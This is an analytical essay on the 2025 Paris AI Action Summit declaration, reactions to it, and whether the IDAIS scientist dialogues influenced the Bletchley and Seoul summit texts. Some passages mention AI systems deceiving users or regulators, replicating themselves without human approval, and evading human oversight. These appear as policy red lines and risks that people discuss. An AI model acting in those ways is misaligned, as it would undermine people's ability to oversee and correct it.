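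Yoshua Bengio was more diplomatic and commented on the summit rather than the statement. In a post that Zvi reprints, he first praised the discussions of innovation in health and the environment. He then wrote that these promises would come true only if people dealt realistically with the risks of frontier models, and that world leaders needed to take those risks "much more seriously". He may have chosen his words carefully because he chaired a report that depended on governments' support.

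On 10 February, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that the leaked draft seemed "optimized to antagonize" the American and British governments, in a post that (Roughly) Daily reproduces. He thought it would annoy the Americans by focusing on diversity, gender and disinformation, and the British by ignoring what governments had agreed about risk at Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, of which he is president, called the declaration extremely vague and unambitious and asked countries not to sign it, according to CSIS.

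After the summit, Tegmark said the statement's weakness had "led countries not to sign", as Davies reports in *'Devoid of any meaning'*. This might be partly true of Britain, but it is hard to believe of the United States. Tegmark's own post had given a different reason for American annoyance.

Other safety campaigners objected to the draft in similar terms. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI told the newsletter Transformer that it was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". An AI governance expert, who did not want to be named, thought governments should at least have declared that they would prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the British AI Safety Institute, made the more practical objection that the draft contained nothing concrete about technical research or government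 testing. Transformer chose whom to quote and openly disliked the draft, so its article isn't a survey of expert opinion. It also quoted Nick Moës, who runs The Future Society and was more positive. He called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public interest platform "promising".

### The Chinese scientists

Andrew Yao, one of the two Chinese conveners, spoke in Paris on the day the statement came out, at an official side event of the new China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions. There is no report that he criticised the statement. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the association gives a formal platform to Yao and two other influential figures: Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council.

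*“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, gives the fullest account of Yao's speech. Yao said AI brought many risks, but he saw a sound foundation for global cooperation on AI security and thought the international scientific community had reached a consensus. When the audience asked about developing countries, he suggested sending their students and scholars to more advanced regions to learn. The account does not list Ya-Qin Zhang, the other Chinese convener, among the distinguished guests.

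Yao sounded much more content than Russell. The institute, which helped organise the event, only summarised the speeches and may have left out awkward remarks. Guest and colleagues had expected close ties to the state to limit what Chinese participants in such dialogues could say, and Yao was speaking on the day his government signed the statement. But he may have liked the text. The organisers of his event wanted all countries to benefit from AI, and the Paris statement is most specific on that subject.

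In *Paris AI Summit*, a report for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (ap Dafydd, 2025), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences complained that many companies "choose not to talk about ethics and safety". Zeng, who sat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, called this completely wrong because developers can make a system both powerful and safe.

On a panel with Bengio, Fu Ying said that science was advancing but that worsening relations between China and the United States were hurting joint efforts to manage the risks. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* also describes a disagreement about open models, which the Paris signatories wanted to promote. Fu thought such models could be easier to regulate. Bengio answered that they could be easier to exploit, although he accepted that outsiders can spot problems in them more easily than in closed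 models.

Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian guest at the Chinese event, argued that managing extreme risks, such as loss of control, requires coordination among the few countries with the most advanced technology. He said each country can mostly deal with misinformation through its own laws. The Paris signatories, by contrast, had made an international promise about information integrity and left out loss of control.

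### Researchers and groups with other priorities

Some academics were glad that the statement said so little about extreme risk. In *The Paris AI Summit*, published two days after the summit, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called it a "welcome shift" away from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability, inclusivity and work. They still regarded the summit as a missed opportunity because the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI.

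Two Stanford professors gave opposite views of the summit in an interview, Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). Fei-Fei Li, who gave the keynote address, found the summit energising and said governments should "lead with science, not science fiction". Rob Reich thought it had reduced safety to an afterthought at a particularly bad time. He also called the final statement "watered-down", which implies an earlier, stronger version, but he gave no evidence of one.

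Many people who worked mainly on present harms were also unhappy with the result. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the text did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Jessica Galissaire of the think tank Renaissance Numérique thought that "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant nothing without a shared definition, and that the signatories had only promised to keep talking about fundamental rights. She blamed the number of countries involved, since drafters seeking wording that everyone can accept often end up with platitudes. Like Moës, she had some hope for the energy observatory.

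Campaigners were more concerned about what was happening around the statement. ARTICLE 19's *AI Summit* (2025) accused the event of paying lip service to human rights while governments moved towards deregulation. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* expressed fear that a supposed AI arms race would push aside the public interest vision the summit was meant to promote.

In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp welcomed the attention to the environment and Current AI, a new public interest initiative. But they thought governments were copying the American pursuit of ever larger models, which would leave power with a handful of companies. Their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, did not join the French government's Coalition for Sustainable AI because the coalition's members accepted no enforceable obligations. The French organisers had chosen jobs, the environment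 and the public interest over extreme risk, but many of the people who had asked for those subjects were still dissatisfied.

### Developers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the longest response of any developer. He called the summit a "missed opportunity" but did not mention the statement. He expected AI systems to be like a new country "populated by highly intelligent people", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, and thought governments were not preparing quickly enough. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks, and on AI's economic effects.

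Amodei's view of security risks was close to the scientists'. He cited the International AI Safety Report on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and added that Anthropic's research had shown that models can deceive their users. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about the safety plans that companies had written for the summit, and to help measure the dangers, partly through outside evaluators. His proposal resembles the scientists' request for independent audits, but it is weaker than their request that developers prove a system safe before release. It would also require little change from Anthropic, because the company had published a plan of this kind in 2023.

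His economic criticism of the statement was a little unfair. He wanted governments to start by monitoring how AI affects work, but the signatories had already recognised the need for a network of observatories to do that.

Amodei departed from the dialogues by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and pay more attention to governing the supply of chips and chipmaking machines, so that authoritarian countries could not use AI to dominate the world militarily. In Venice, the scientists had asked states to keep cooperation on safety separate from competition over capabilities. Fu Ying made a similar request in Paris, saying that AI safety governance should "transcend geopolitical interference", according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Eleven days later, in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) complained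 that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms".

The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control while each tried to stay ahead, and an American government could restrict chip exports to China and still discuss tests for biological weapons with Chinese experts. Amodei wanted more international discussion of security risks, but he did not say whether China should take part. In practice, pursuing either aim would make the other harder to achieve. The Venice signatories hoped to verify safety claims partly through mechanisms built into AI chips, and China would have little reason to accept these mechanisms from countries that were trying to deny it the chips.

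Other company leaders were more optimistic. Sundar Pichai of Google said on 10 February that "the biggest risk could be missing out," according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*. Arthur Mensch of Mistral wanted Europe and the rest of the world to adopt AI faster. Sam Altman of OpenAI noticed "very different energy" from the earlier summits, and OpenAI executives said government leaders had talked to them privately more about getting data centres than about safety. These remarks show what the companies wanted from the summit, but none of them is about the statement.

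It is less clear what Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought of the summit. In a post, he thanked the organisers for useful discussions and said such events were critical for bringing governments, industry, academics and civil society together to embrace the opportunities and reduce the risks. Zvi Mowshowitz interprets this as an extremely polite way of giving an urgent warning, but the post reads more like ordinary courtesy. Just before the summit, though, Hassabis said elsewhere that AGI could arrive within five years and that economists and philosophers should spend more time on what people want from it.

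Hugging Face was the only company on the first list of signatories, and the statement's support for open models suited the company's business. The Partnership on AI also signed. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, told Axios that the right people were discussing safety in Paris, even if the official outcome brought no tangible progress.

Some companies did more about safety than their speeches suggest. Shortly before the summit, the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the American start-up Magic joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The only public sign of this was a change to a list on a website, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI had just issued safety frameworks. Zvi, usually a severe critic, liked parts of them, including Microsoft's plan to test its most powerful models throughout training and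 xAI's admission that its plans for loss of control were unfinished. No company presented its framework at the summit, CSIS notes. Executives talked there about innovation and their new products.

### Vance's speech and the American refusal

US Vice President JD Vance addressed the leaders on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He said the United States would work with partners, but not with authoritarian governments that used AI for censorship and surveillance. He left before the next speech, by European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

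Vance also argued that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Zvi replies that the biggest American developers have consistently opposed the relevant laws in public and in private, though readers can't verify the private opposition. Reich thought the success of DeepSeek, a newcomer, had disproved the idea that safety advocacy was only a cover for protecting established companies. Vance's argument also doesn't fit most signatories of the dialogues, who are academics, but it is reasonable to ask whether it applies to the company heads who signed with them.

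The United States did not immediately explain why it refused to sign, Reuters reported. CSIS writes that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account matches press reports of American demands during the drafting, so it may come from the same sources.

Tasioulas and colleagues examined Vance's speech for the reasons behind the refusal and found that he agreed with the statement more than the refusal suggests. Like the signatories, he opposed market concentration and wanted AI to benefit workers, promising that it would help them rather than replace them. The clearest conflicts were over energy, where Vance put growth first, and over free speech, where he attacked European rules that made American companies police "so-called misinformation". The only risk named in the Paris statement is to information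 integrity, so the American government objected even to the little the signatories had written about risk.

European leaders were moving in the same direction. Von der Leyen also chose an optimistic theme and announced €50 billion of public money for AI, on top of the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged. The Commission was withdrawing its proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Vance said he was pleased to notice a "deregulatory flavor" in many conversations at the summit.

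### Why Britain did not sign

A spokesman for the prime minister said Britain refused to sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Earlier that day, a spokesperson had told Reuters that discussions were continuing and that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest.

Few commentators believed that this was the whole explanation. Tasioulas and colleagues thought Britain wanted to stay close to the United States and preferred lighter regulation than the EU did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the British government's only coherent policy was to avoid annoying the Americans. Before the summit, Bradley had said that if the United States did not sign, Britain should strongly consider refusing as well.

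Another, more flattering explanation is that Britain was defending the Bletchley consensus. Ap Dafydd reports this as a likely reason, but in nearly the same words as Tegmark's post two days earlier, so the report probably isn't independent evidence.

The official reason is at least consistent with what the government did next. Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said that Britain would legislate to make companies hand over their models for testing, according to a post that Zvi quotes. A government that only wanted light regulation would probably not have promised that. But the name change also dropped a word that the new American administration disliked, and a British government concerned mainly about weapons and cyberattacks could have signed the declaration and published its own statement on those risks. The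 most likely explanation is that the declaration offered Britain too little to justify disagreeing publicly with Washington.

The British objection only partly matches the scientists'. "National security" may well include biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not obviously a system that escapes human control, a risk the spokesman did not mention.

### China's signature and the number of signatories

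China signed the declaration and raised no public objections. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, representing President Xi Jinping, said China was willing to work with others to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). On the sidelines of the summit, the Chinese association launched a six-point initiative on safety cooperation and inclusive development, according to MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025). The association is unlikely to do much, according to Geopolitechs, because it has no secretariat and no clear authority to test models.

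Vance's attack on European rules shocked some Chinese delegates, who had assumed that the United States and the EU agreed on AI safety. A few hoped that the split would bring China and Europe closer, but most were sceptical. Others expected interest in safety to decline until scientists could show that existential risks were imminent or already occurring.

Australia also signed, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources defended the result, writing in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) that the text "builds on the work of the Bletchley and Seoul Summit Declarations". That description is generous, since the signatories praised both summits but dropped the commitments on frontier AI made there.

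Published counts of the signatories range from 57 to 64, mainly because the French presidency's first list numbers 58 countries but names Estonia twice, and because sources disagree about which organisations to include. Tasioulas and colleagues give 57 states. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on the day, CSIS counts 61 "countries and regional blocs", and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories. All four figures can be derived from the first list, although CSIS and HCAMag do not explain how they counted.

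| Count | How to reach it from the first list |
|---|---|
| 57 | Countries, with Estonia counted once |
| 58 | Numbered entries for countries, with Estonia counted twice |
| 61 | The 58 entries, the European Commission, the African Union Commission and the Council of Europe |
| 64 | The 61 above, the UN, UNESCO and the OECD |

The list of signatories includes 57 countries. It has 73 numbered entries because Hugging Face, research institutes and other organisations also signed.

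### How far the critics agreed

Amodei, Bengio, Miotti, and Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues all described the summit as a missed or wasted opportunity, but they had wanted different things from it. Bengio and Miotti wanted governments to act on the risks of frontier AI. So did Amodei, who also wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI. Tasioulas and his colleagues wanted democracies to agree on regulation, and were pleased to hear less about the danger that most worried Bengio.

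The most common complaint among critics was that the text was vague. Bradley and Galissaire both used the word "platitudes", one about the draft and the other about the final statement, and the British government asked for more practical clarity. But more precise wording would not have satisfied all of them. A firm promise on human rights would have pleased ARTICLE 19 but left Russell just as angry, and firm thresholds for dangerous models would have done little to reassure campaigners worried about the power of large companies.

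The American government, by contrast, seems to have disliked what was in the statement rather than what was missing. Some safety advocates were nevertheless proud that the United States and Britain had refused to sign. Connor Axiotes, whom Zvi quotes, was less sure how happy to be, because neither country seemed to have refused in order to take a stand for AI safety.

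## How much the dialogues had shaped the earlier summit texts

The Bletchley and Seoul texts came much closer than the Paris statement to what the scientists wanted. Whether the dialogues had any effect on those earlier texts matters for interpreting the Paris statement. Critics who wrote that the Paris summit had "sidelined" the scientists assumed that governments had listened to them before. If governments had not, the scientists had no influence to lose, and the Paris statement is not evidence that their influence was shallow.

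The dialogues influenced a summit text if governments would have written it differently had the scientists never met. This is a stricter test than resemblance, because two groups that read the same research and share the same worries will independently write similar sentences. It also separates the influence of the dialogues from that of their participants. Bengio, Russell and Hinton were already famous when the dialogues began in October 2023, and did not need a joint statement to be heard by ministers.

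Nobody can know for certain what would have happened in 2023 without the dialogues, but some kinds of evidence would help show whether they influenced the summit texts. The scientists must have finished early enough for the drafters to use their work. An unusual phrase or proposal that occurs in both texts is stronger evidence than a common one, because it is less likely to be a coincidence. It would also help if a drafter said where an idea came from, or if the same person was involved in both processes. There should also be no likelier source for the idea.

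### Bletchley came too soon

The first dialogue took place in October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the full Oxford statement on 31 October, one day before governments issued the Bletchley Declaration. By then the governments had finished most of their negotiations, so the published statement almost certainly came too late to change the declaration's text.

A participant could have passed on the ideas privately in the weeks between the two meetings. Sana Khareghani, who signed the Oxford statement as a professor at King's College London, had previously run the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and presumably still knew people there. But as a former official she could only have made suggestions, and by October the government had been planning its summit for months.

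Research usually takes much longer to reach official documents. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, examined 230,737 scientific papers that intergovernmental organisations had cited in policy documents from 2015 to 2023. On average, a paper was first cited one to two years after publication, though papers by the most influential scientists were generally cited sooner. The comparison is loose, because a joint appeal to governments is not a journal article and summit declarations don't list references. It still suggests that the Oxford proposals were too recent to be expected in the Bletchley Declaration, and that Paris, 15 months later, was the first summit by which they had had the usual time to reach governments.

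The wording offers little evidence that the Oxford statement shaped the Bletchley declaration. The Oxford statement called for AI systems to be "demonstrably aligned with their designer's intent" and the declaration refers to "alignment with human intent", but alignment was already the standard term in the field. The declaration's best-known word, "catastrophic", does not appear in the Oxford statement, which refers to "existential risk". Both groups wanted an international research network. The declaration includes none of the more distinctive Oxford proposals, such as registering models, shutting down every copy of a dangerous system and spending a third of research budgets on safety.

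### Who set the British agenda

Britain's interest in extreme risk more likely came from sources other than the dialogues. Ritchie and colleagues describe how the government's priorities changed in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4, as well as new regulators, strict certification and rules on liability. The signatories included Stuart Russell and Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur.

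In May, the US-based Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The three executives met Rishi Sunak that month, discussed how severe the existential risk was, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one in June.

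He also put Hogarth in charge of a taskforce that the government had announced in the spring with £100 million, mainly to secure Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage people to use the technology. Under Hogarth, who had publicly warned against a race to build artificial general intelligence, its focus shifted to safety. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" had recently become a common term in debates about regulating the most powerful models. This all happened before the scientists met at Ditchley Park.

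Ritchie and colleagues do not mention the dialogues in their account of how the Bletchley summit came about, but this proves little because they were writing a history of British policy. They work at the research centre GovAI, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was the lead author of an influential 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation. They might therefore be inclined to stress their own circle's ideas, but the order of events does not depend on their opinions.

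The dialogues and the summit may also have drawn on the same research. On the day the Oxford statement appeared in full, Guest and colleagues published their guide for organisers of such meetings. One of them, Fynn Heide, had signed the statement. The guide includes a plan to license the largest training runs, test models before release and track large computer clusters. The Oxford signatories wanted something similar. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that their plan resembles proposals in two papers from earlier in 2023, one of them Anderljung's. A British official who had read those papers could have arrived at much of the Bletchley agenda without hearing about the Ditchley Park meeting.

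Even the demand that developers prove their systems safe was already being made in Westminster. After the March letter, the Conservative MP Damian Collins told the House of Commons that companies should have to show that their systems were safe, rather than leaving users to prove they had been harmed.

Scientists probably did a lot to make ministers take extreme risks seriously at Bletchley, but through open letters and alongside executives who could get a meeting with the prime minister, rather than through the dialogues. Personal standing also seems to help scientists influence policy. Asatani and colleagues matched 2,450 climate-modelling papers by scientists who were influential in policy with papers by others on nearly the same subjects. Policy documents cited half of the influential scientists' papers and 28 per cent of the others, perhaps because the influential scientists had closer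 relationships with officials. Bengio and Russell would have had that kind of standing without the dialogues.

The British government was also unlikely to adopt the parts of the Oxford statement that required new laws. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He preferred having government experts test models to creating a licensing system.

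The dialogue may have had more effect on China's attendance than on the text. According to Ritchie and colleagues, some Conservatives opposed inviting China, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less but did not know whether it would accept the invitation. Meanwhile, several well-known Chinese scientists, including the chairman of the quasi-official Beijing Academy of AI, had agreed at a meeting near Oxford that AI might threaten humanity's existence. That could have made it easier for Chinese officials to sign a milder warning, but the only evidence for this here is the timing.

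### Seoul and the Beijing red lines

Drafters had more time before Seoul, because the scientists agreed on their red lines in Beijing about ten weeks before the summit. The wording is also very similar. The scientists wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and the ministers in Seoul listed among severe risks that a model might replicate and adapt itself "without explicit human approval or permission".

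The table compares the Seoul Ministerial Statement with the IDAIS Beijing statement and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the day before the ministers' statement. The text of the Seoul statement comes from the Australian government's reprint, and the text of the Beijing statement comes from IDAIS.

| Subject | Seoul ministers | Beijing scientists | Company commitments |
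|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | "without explicit human approval or permission" | "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Not mentioned |
| Deception | One way of evading human oversight | Misleading designers or regulators about the other red lines | Not mentioned |
| Weapons | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons | Help with designing weapons of mass destruction | Not mentioned |
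| Cyberattacks | Not mentioned | A red line | Not mentioned as a risk from models |
| Thresholds | Where risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations" | Only for registering models and training runs | Where severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable |
| How to assess risks or set thresholds | "implemented safeguards", "deployment contexts", "other relevant risk factors" | No such list | The same three phrases, in the same order |

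The first row is the best textual evidence that the dialogues influenced any summit, but it is not very strong. Specialists in testing AI models had been using the ministers' phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" since 2023, so the ministers could have found both the danger and its name elsewhere. "Explicit human approval" is also a fairly natural way to describe what such a system would lack.

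If the drafters worked from the Beijing list, they made some odd choices. They left out power seeking and cyberattacks, although governments at Bletchley had singled out cybersecurity as a special concern. The scientists wanted to prohibit certain abilities, but the ministers described them as possible sources of severe risk and planned further work, without calling anything a red line.

The last two rows give an example of a clear textual connection. The ministers' criteria for assessing risks follow the companies' criteria for setting thresholds almost phrase by phrase, so either one text was the model for the other or the same people worked on both. Britain and South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, were responsible for both documents. The ministers' plan for thresholds therefore very probably grew out of the work on the company commitments. According to Ritchie and colleagues, those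 commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the scientists met in Beijing.

China's behaviour suggests that the Beijing meeting had little influence. Two months after Chinese officials reportedly welcomed the red lines, China was "not part of the agreements" in Seoul (MLex, 2024), so it did not sign the one summit text that resembles the Beijing list. The Chinese government may have had diplomatic reasons unrelated to the text's content.

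The Bletchley Declaration would almost certainly have been the same without the dialogues. The Seoul Ministerial Statement might have been slightly different, most likely in its paragraph on systems that evade human oversight. A drafter's account could change this assessment, particularly for Seoul, because published texts do not show who sent suggestions to whom.

### Wording, institutions and rules

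A summit text mainly shows influence on wording, which is the shallowest kind because the next host can easily leave a phrase out. Influence on institutions is deeper because a government institute has staff and a budget, and someone has to decide to close it. Influence on binding rules is deeper still because companies have to obey them whatever the next summit covers, although a new government can repeal them.

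The wording on extreme risk disappeared in Paris, but the British and American safety institutes and the expert panel behind the International AI Safety Report all lasted in some form. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes these three as the more tangible results of Bletchley.

The Report depended least on the Paris statement. Ministers in Seoul had already resolved to work together on future reports about AI risk, and the second edition appeared in February 2026 although governments in Paris had not asked for one. The Report is also the institution most closely connected to the dialogues, since all four conveners worked on it. Britain would probably have commissioned it without the dialogues, and Bengio, a Turing laureate, was an obvious choice as chair. But he had worked with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Ditchley Park only weeks before his appointment, which may have made it easier to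 recruit them.

The scientists had less influence on the safety institutes. The Oxford signatories did ask for "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions", and the governments in Seoul set out to build a network of institutes. But *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model to a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023, half a year before the first dialogue. Guest also co-wrote the guide for organisers of safety dialogues, so he had no obvious reason to play down their role.

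By the Seoul summit, the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed Britain's example and set up AI safety institutes, according to the UK government. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with such institutes by October 2024, though their resources varied widely. Britain had promised its institute £100 million until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024 and 2025. The British, American and Japanese institutes could test models and advise on standards but had no power to regulate companies.

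After the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute also lost the word "safety" from its name in 2025. Both institutes survived, but the new names suggest that their priorities changed. Both still suited a government worried about weapons and cyberattacks. The scientists also worried about AI systems escaping human control, which "security" covers less clearly.

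The companies' safety frameworks also continued after Paris, and the practice spread in China, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a framework. But the Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly. A company could decide to accept more risk, publish its reasons and still say it has a framework. So the existence of these frameworks in 2026 does not show that the limits agreed in 2024 are still in place.

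The summits produced no binding rules, and the rules that resembled the scientists' requests came from elsewhere. In the week of the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required American developers of unusually advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The Oxford signatories asked for similar disclosure, but their statement appeared the same week, too late for Biden's officials to use. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, three weeks before the Paris summit. The EU had also begun writing rules for general-purpose models into its AI Act before the first dialogue.

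By 2026, the governments concerned had become less supportive of binding rules. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes US policy as voluntary and focused on security and adoption, and reports that the EU has deferred parts of the AI Act.

### The argument that the influence was shallow

The evidence is fairly strong that the dialogues had little influence on governments. Their clearest possible contribution was a few words agreed in Seoul, which the Paris declaration left out. The institutes and company frameworks survived, but they came from the British government and the developers. The Report is a partial exception, but it is not allowed to recommend policies. If the scientists had changed what governments believed, at least one Seoul signatory should have objected publicly when the subject disappeared from the Paris draft.

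The Paris statement alone cannot show how much the dialogues influenced ministries, regulators or Chinese policy. A host with other priorities drafted it, and some sixty governments had to accept every line. An official might agree entirely with the scientists, work on a domestic law and still let the statement pass. Guest and colleagues expected dialogues to work gradually, by changing how participants and people around them understood the risks and by building trust between countries. They compared the dialogues to the networks of experts that seem to have helped with nuclear arms control. Such effects could take years and might never appear in a communiqué.

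British policy partly supports the reply. In February 2024, the government wrote that all countries would eventually want to place binding requirements on the developers of highly capable AI, a clear change from its position a year earlier. Labour went further in its election manifesto that summer, promising to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The summit texts don't show this change. However, Ritchie and colleagues describe plenty of domestic pressure for it, including from Labour's Peter Kyle and British think tanks, and no law had followed when they wrote in 2025. The British case is therefore good evidence that ministries can change position without a summit, but it does little to show that the dialogues caused this change.

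The reply also has a weakness. If no summit text can be evidence against the scientists' influence, their supporters need some other evidence for it.

### Uptake outside the summits

Some people outside government have explicitly credited the dialogues. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, the World Economic Forum (2025) published a proposal for "behavioural red lines" for AI systems. Its examples include AI systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into computer systems and helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. The article cites the Beijing statement as an earlier version of a similar concept. Researchers have also used the Beijing list, as Buhl and colleagues did in their sketch of a safety case. These uses are better documented than any effect on Bletchley or Seoul, but neither the forum nor the researchers have authority over companies.

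Chinese policy is the most important place to look for the dialogues' influence, because the scientists had unusually good access in China. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, published by the organisers, quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, as saying in 2024 that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. Zhang was in a good position to know, but he had an interest in the dialogues' success. He did not name any policy, regulation or ministry, so his remark is worth following up but does not by itself show that any government used the statements.

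Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who advises China's State Council, took part in the Beijing dialogue, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. He could take its ideas to senior officials without waiting for a summit, so what Zhang claims was at least possible. Confirming it would require a Chinese official who credits the dialogues, or a regulation with some of the more unusual features of the Beijing list, such as a separate ban on deceiving regulators.

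The yellow lines in the Shanghai framework resemble the early-warning thresholds the scientists proposed in Venice. But Western companies had also written such thresholds into their policies, and the framework comes from a laboratory and a social enterprise rather than a regulator.

China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it was still building up in 2026, according to Brookings. The scientists had asked for some kind of international body in each of their Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements. But the proposal alone is weak evidence of their influence, because a Chinese government that wanted more say over global rules would have had reason to found such a body without their advice. The organization's tasks would be more informative, especially if they included checking whether member states enforce red lines.

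The scientists' priorities may have moved closer to those of governments. According to Tsinghua University, at their 2026 London meeting they concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, and mentioned loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead. They expected that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities, which is reason enough for the change of emphasis. But because security agencies already worry about such attacks, it will be even harder to tell whether the scientists influenced governments if they now adopt measures like those in the London declaration.

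## How far the host decides what a summit says, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak's government put extreme risk on the agenda at Bletchley largely without help from the dialogues. If one host could add the subject, the next could drop it, and neither decision would be much evidence of what other governments thought of the scientists. Whether this explains the Paris statement depends on how much power a host has, and on what happened at the summits that Britain did not run alone.

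### What a host controls

The host first chooses the summit's name. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit, and guests could tell from each name what to expect. Switzerland, the next host, chose a more neutral name, the Geneva AI Summit. The Swiss official Katharina Frey told ThePrint that the name fits the country's values.

The host also chooses the themes and the guests. Velasco and colleagues, whose memo drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, found that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. They saw an advantage in this, because presidents and prime ministers put more effort into a meeting they can shape, and their involvement helps officials get promises from other governments and companies. Stricter rules might have made the series more consistent but less attractive to leaders.

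The summits have no permanent staff, so each host sets up its own secretariat to handle logistics, records and contacts with other governments. According to the memo, this can lead to patchy records and lost knowledge. The lack of a permanent office and the French government's other priorities may help explain why the Seoul plan for risk thresholds was missing in Paris.

The host also usually writes the draft. Before the New Delhi summit, officials of the EU's member states received a revised version of the declaration. Its opening lines, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), match the final text except for a blank where the number of countries would go, so they were written before the signatories were known.

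The host needs every signatory's agreement, which limits its power to add a subject more than its power to leave one out. Britain needed 27 other countries and the EU to accept its sentence on catastrophic harm, whereas France only had to omit the subject from its draft and see whether anyone would hold up the agreement over it.

Velasco and her colleagues wanted to limit the host's power. They proposed a core group of 15 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, Britain, France and India, to set the agenda on the most advanced AI. Three successive hosts would share a multi-year plan, and each would keep a separate track for its own subjects. France could then have held its sessions on work and culture, while the core group decided whether to discuss thresholds. Under the memo's proposal, hosts would still make the final decision on what their summits produced.

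Governments have not adopted the plan. In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues wrote that the series still relied on informal structures, "host-driven agendas" and an ad hoc secretariat, and they renewed their main proposals. Nobody seems to dispute that hosts are free to set the agenda. But Bengio co-wrote both documents, and he and his co-authors argue in both for sustained work on frontier AI, so they are not neutral about how France and India used that freedom.

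### Four summits under different hosts

If hosts largely decide what a summit text contains, the text should follow the host's own plans and change when the host changes, even if most of the guests stay the same. The table compares the four summits and shows what else changed between them.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Britain | South Korea and Britain | France, with India as co-chair | India |
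| Countries behind the main text | 28 | 27 | 57 | 87 |
| US president | Biden | Biden | Trump | Trump |
| Did the US sign? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| British government | Conservative | Conservative | Labour | Labour |
| Did Britain sign? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scientists' requests met at least in part, out of 12 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1, or 2 on a generous reading |

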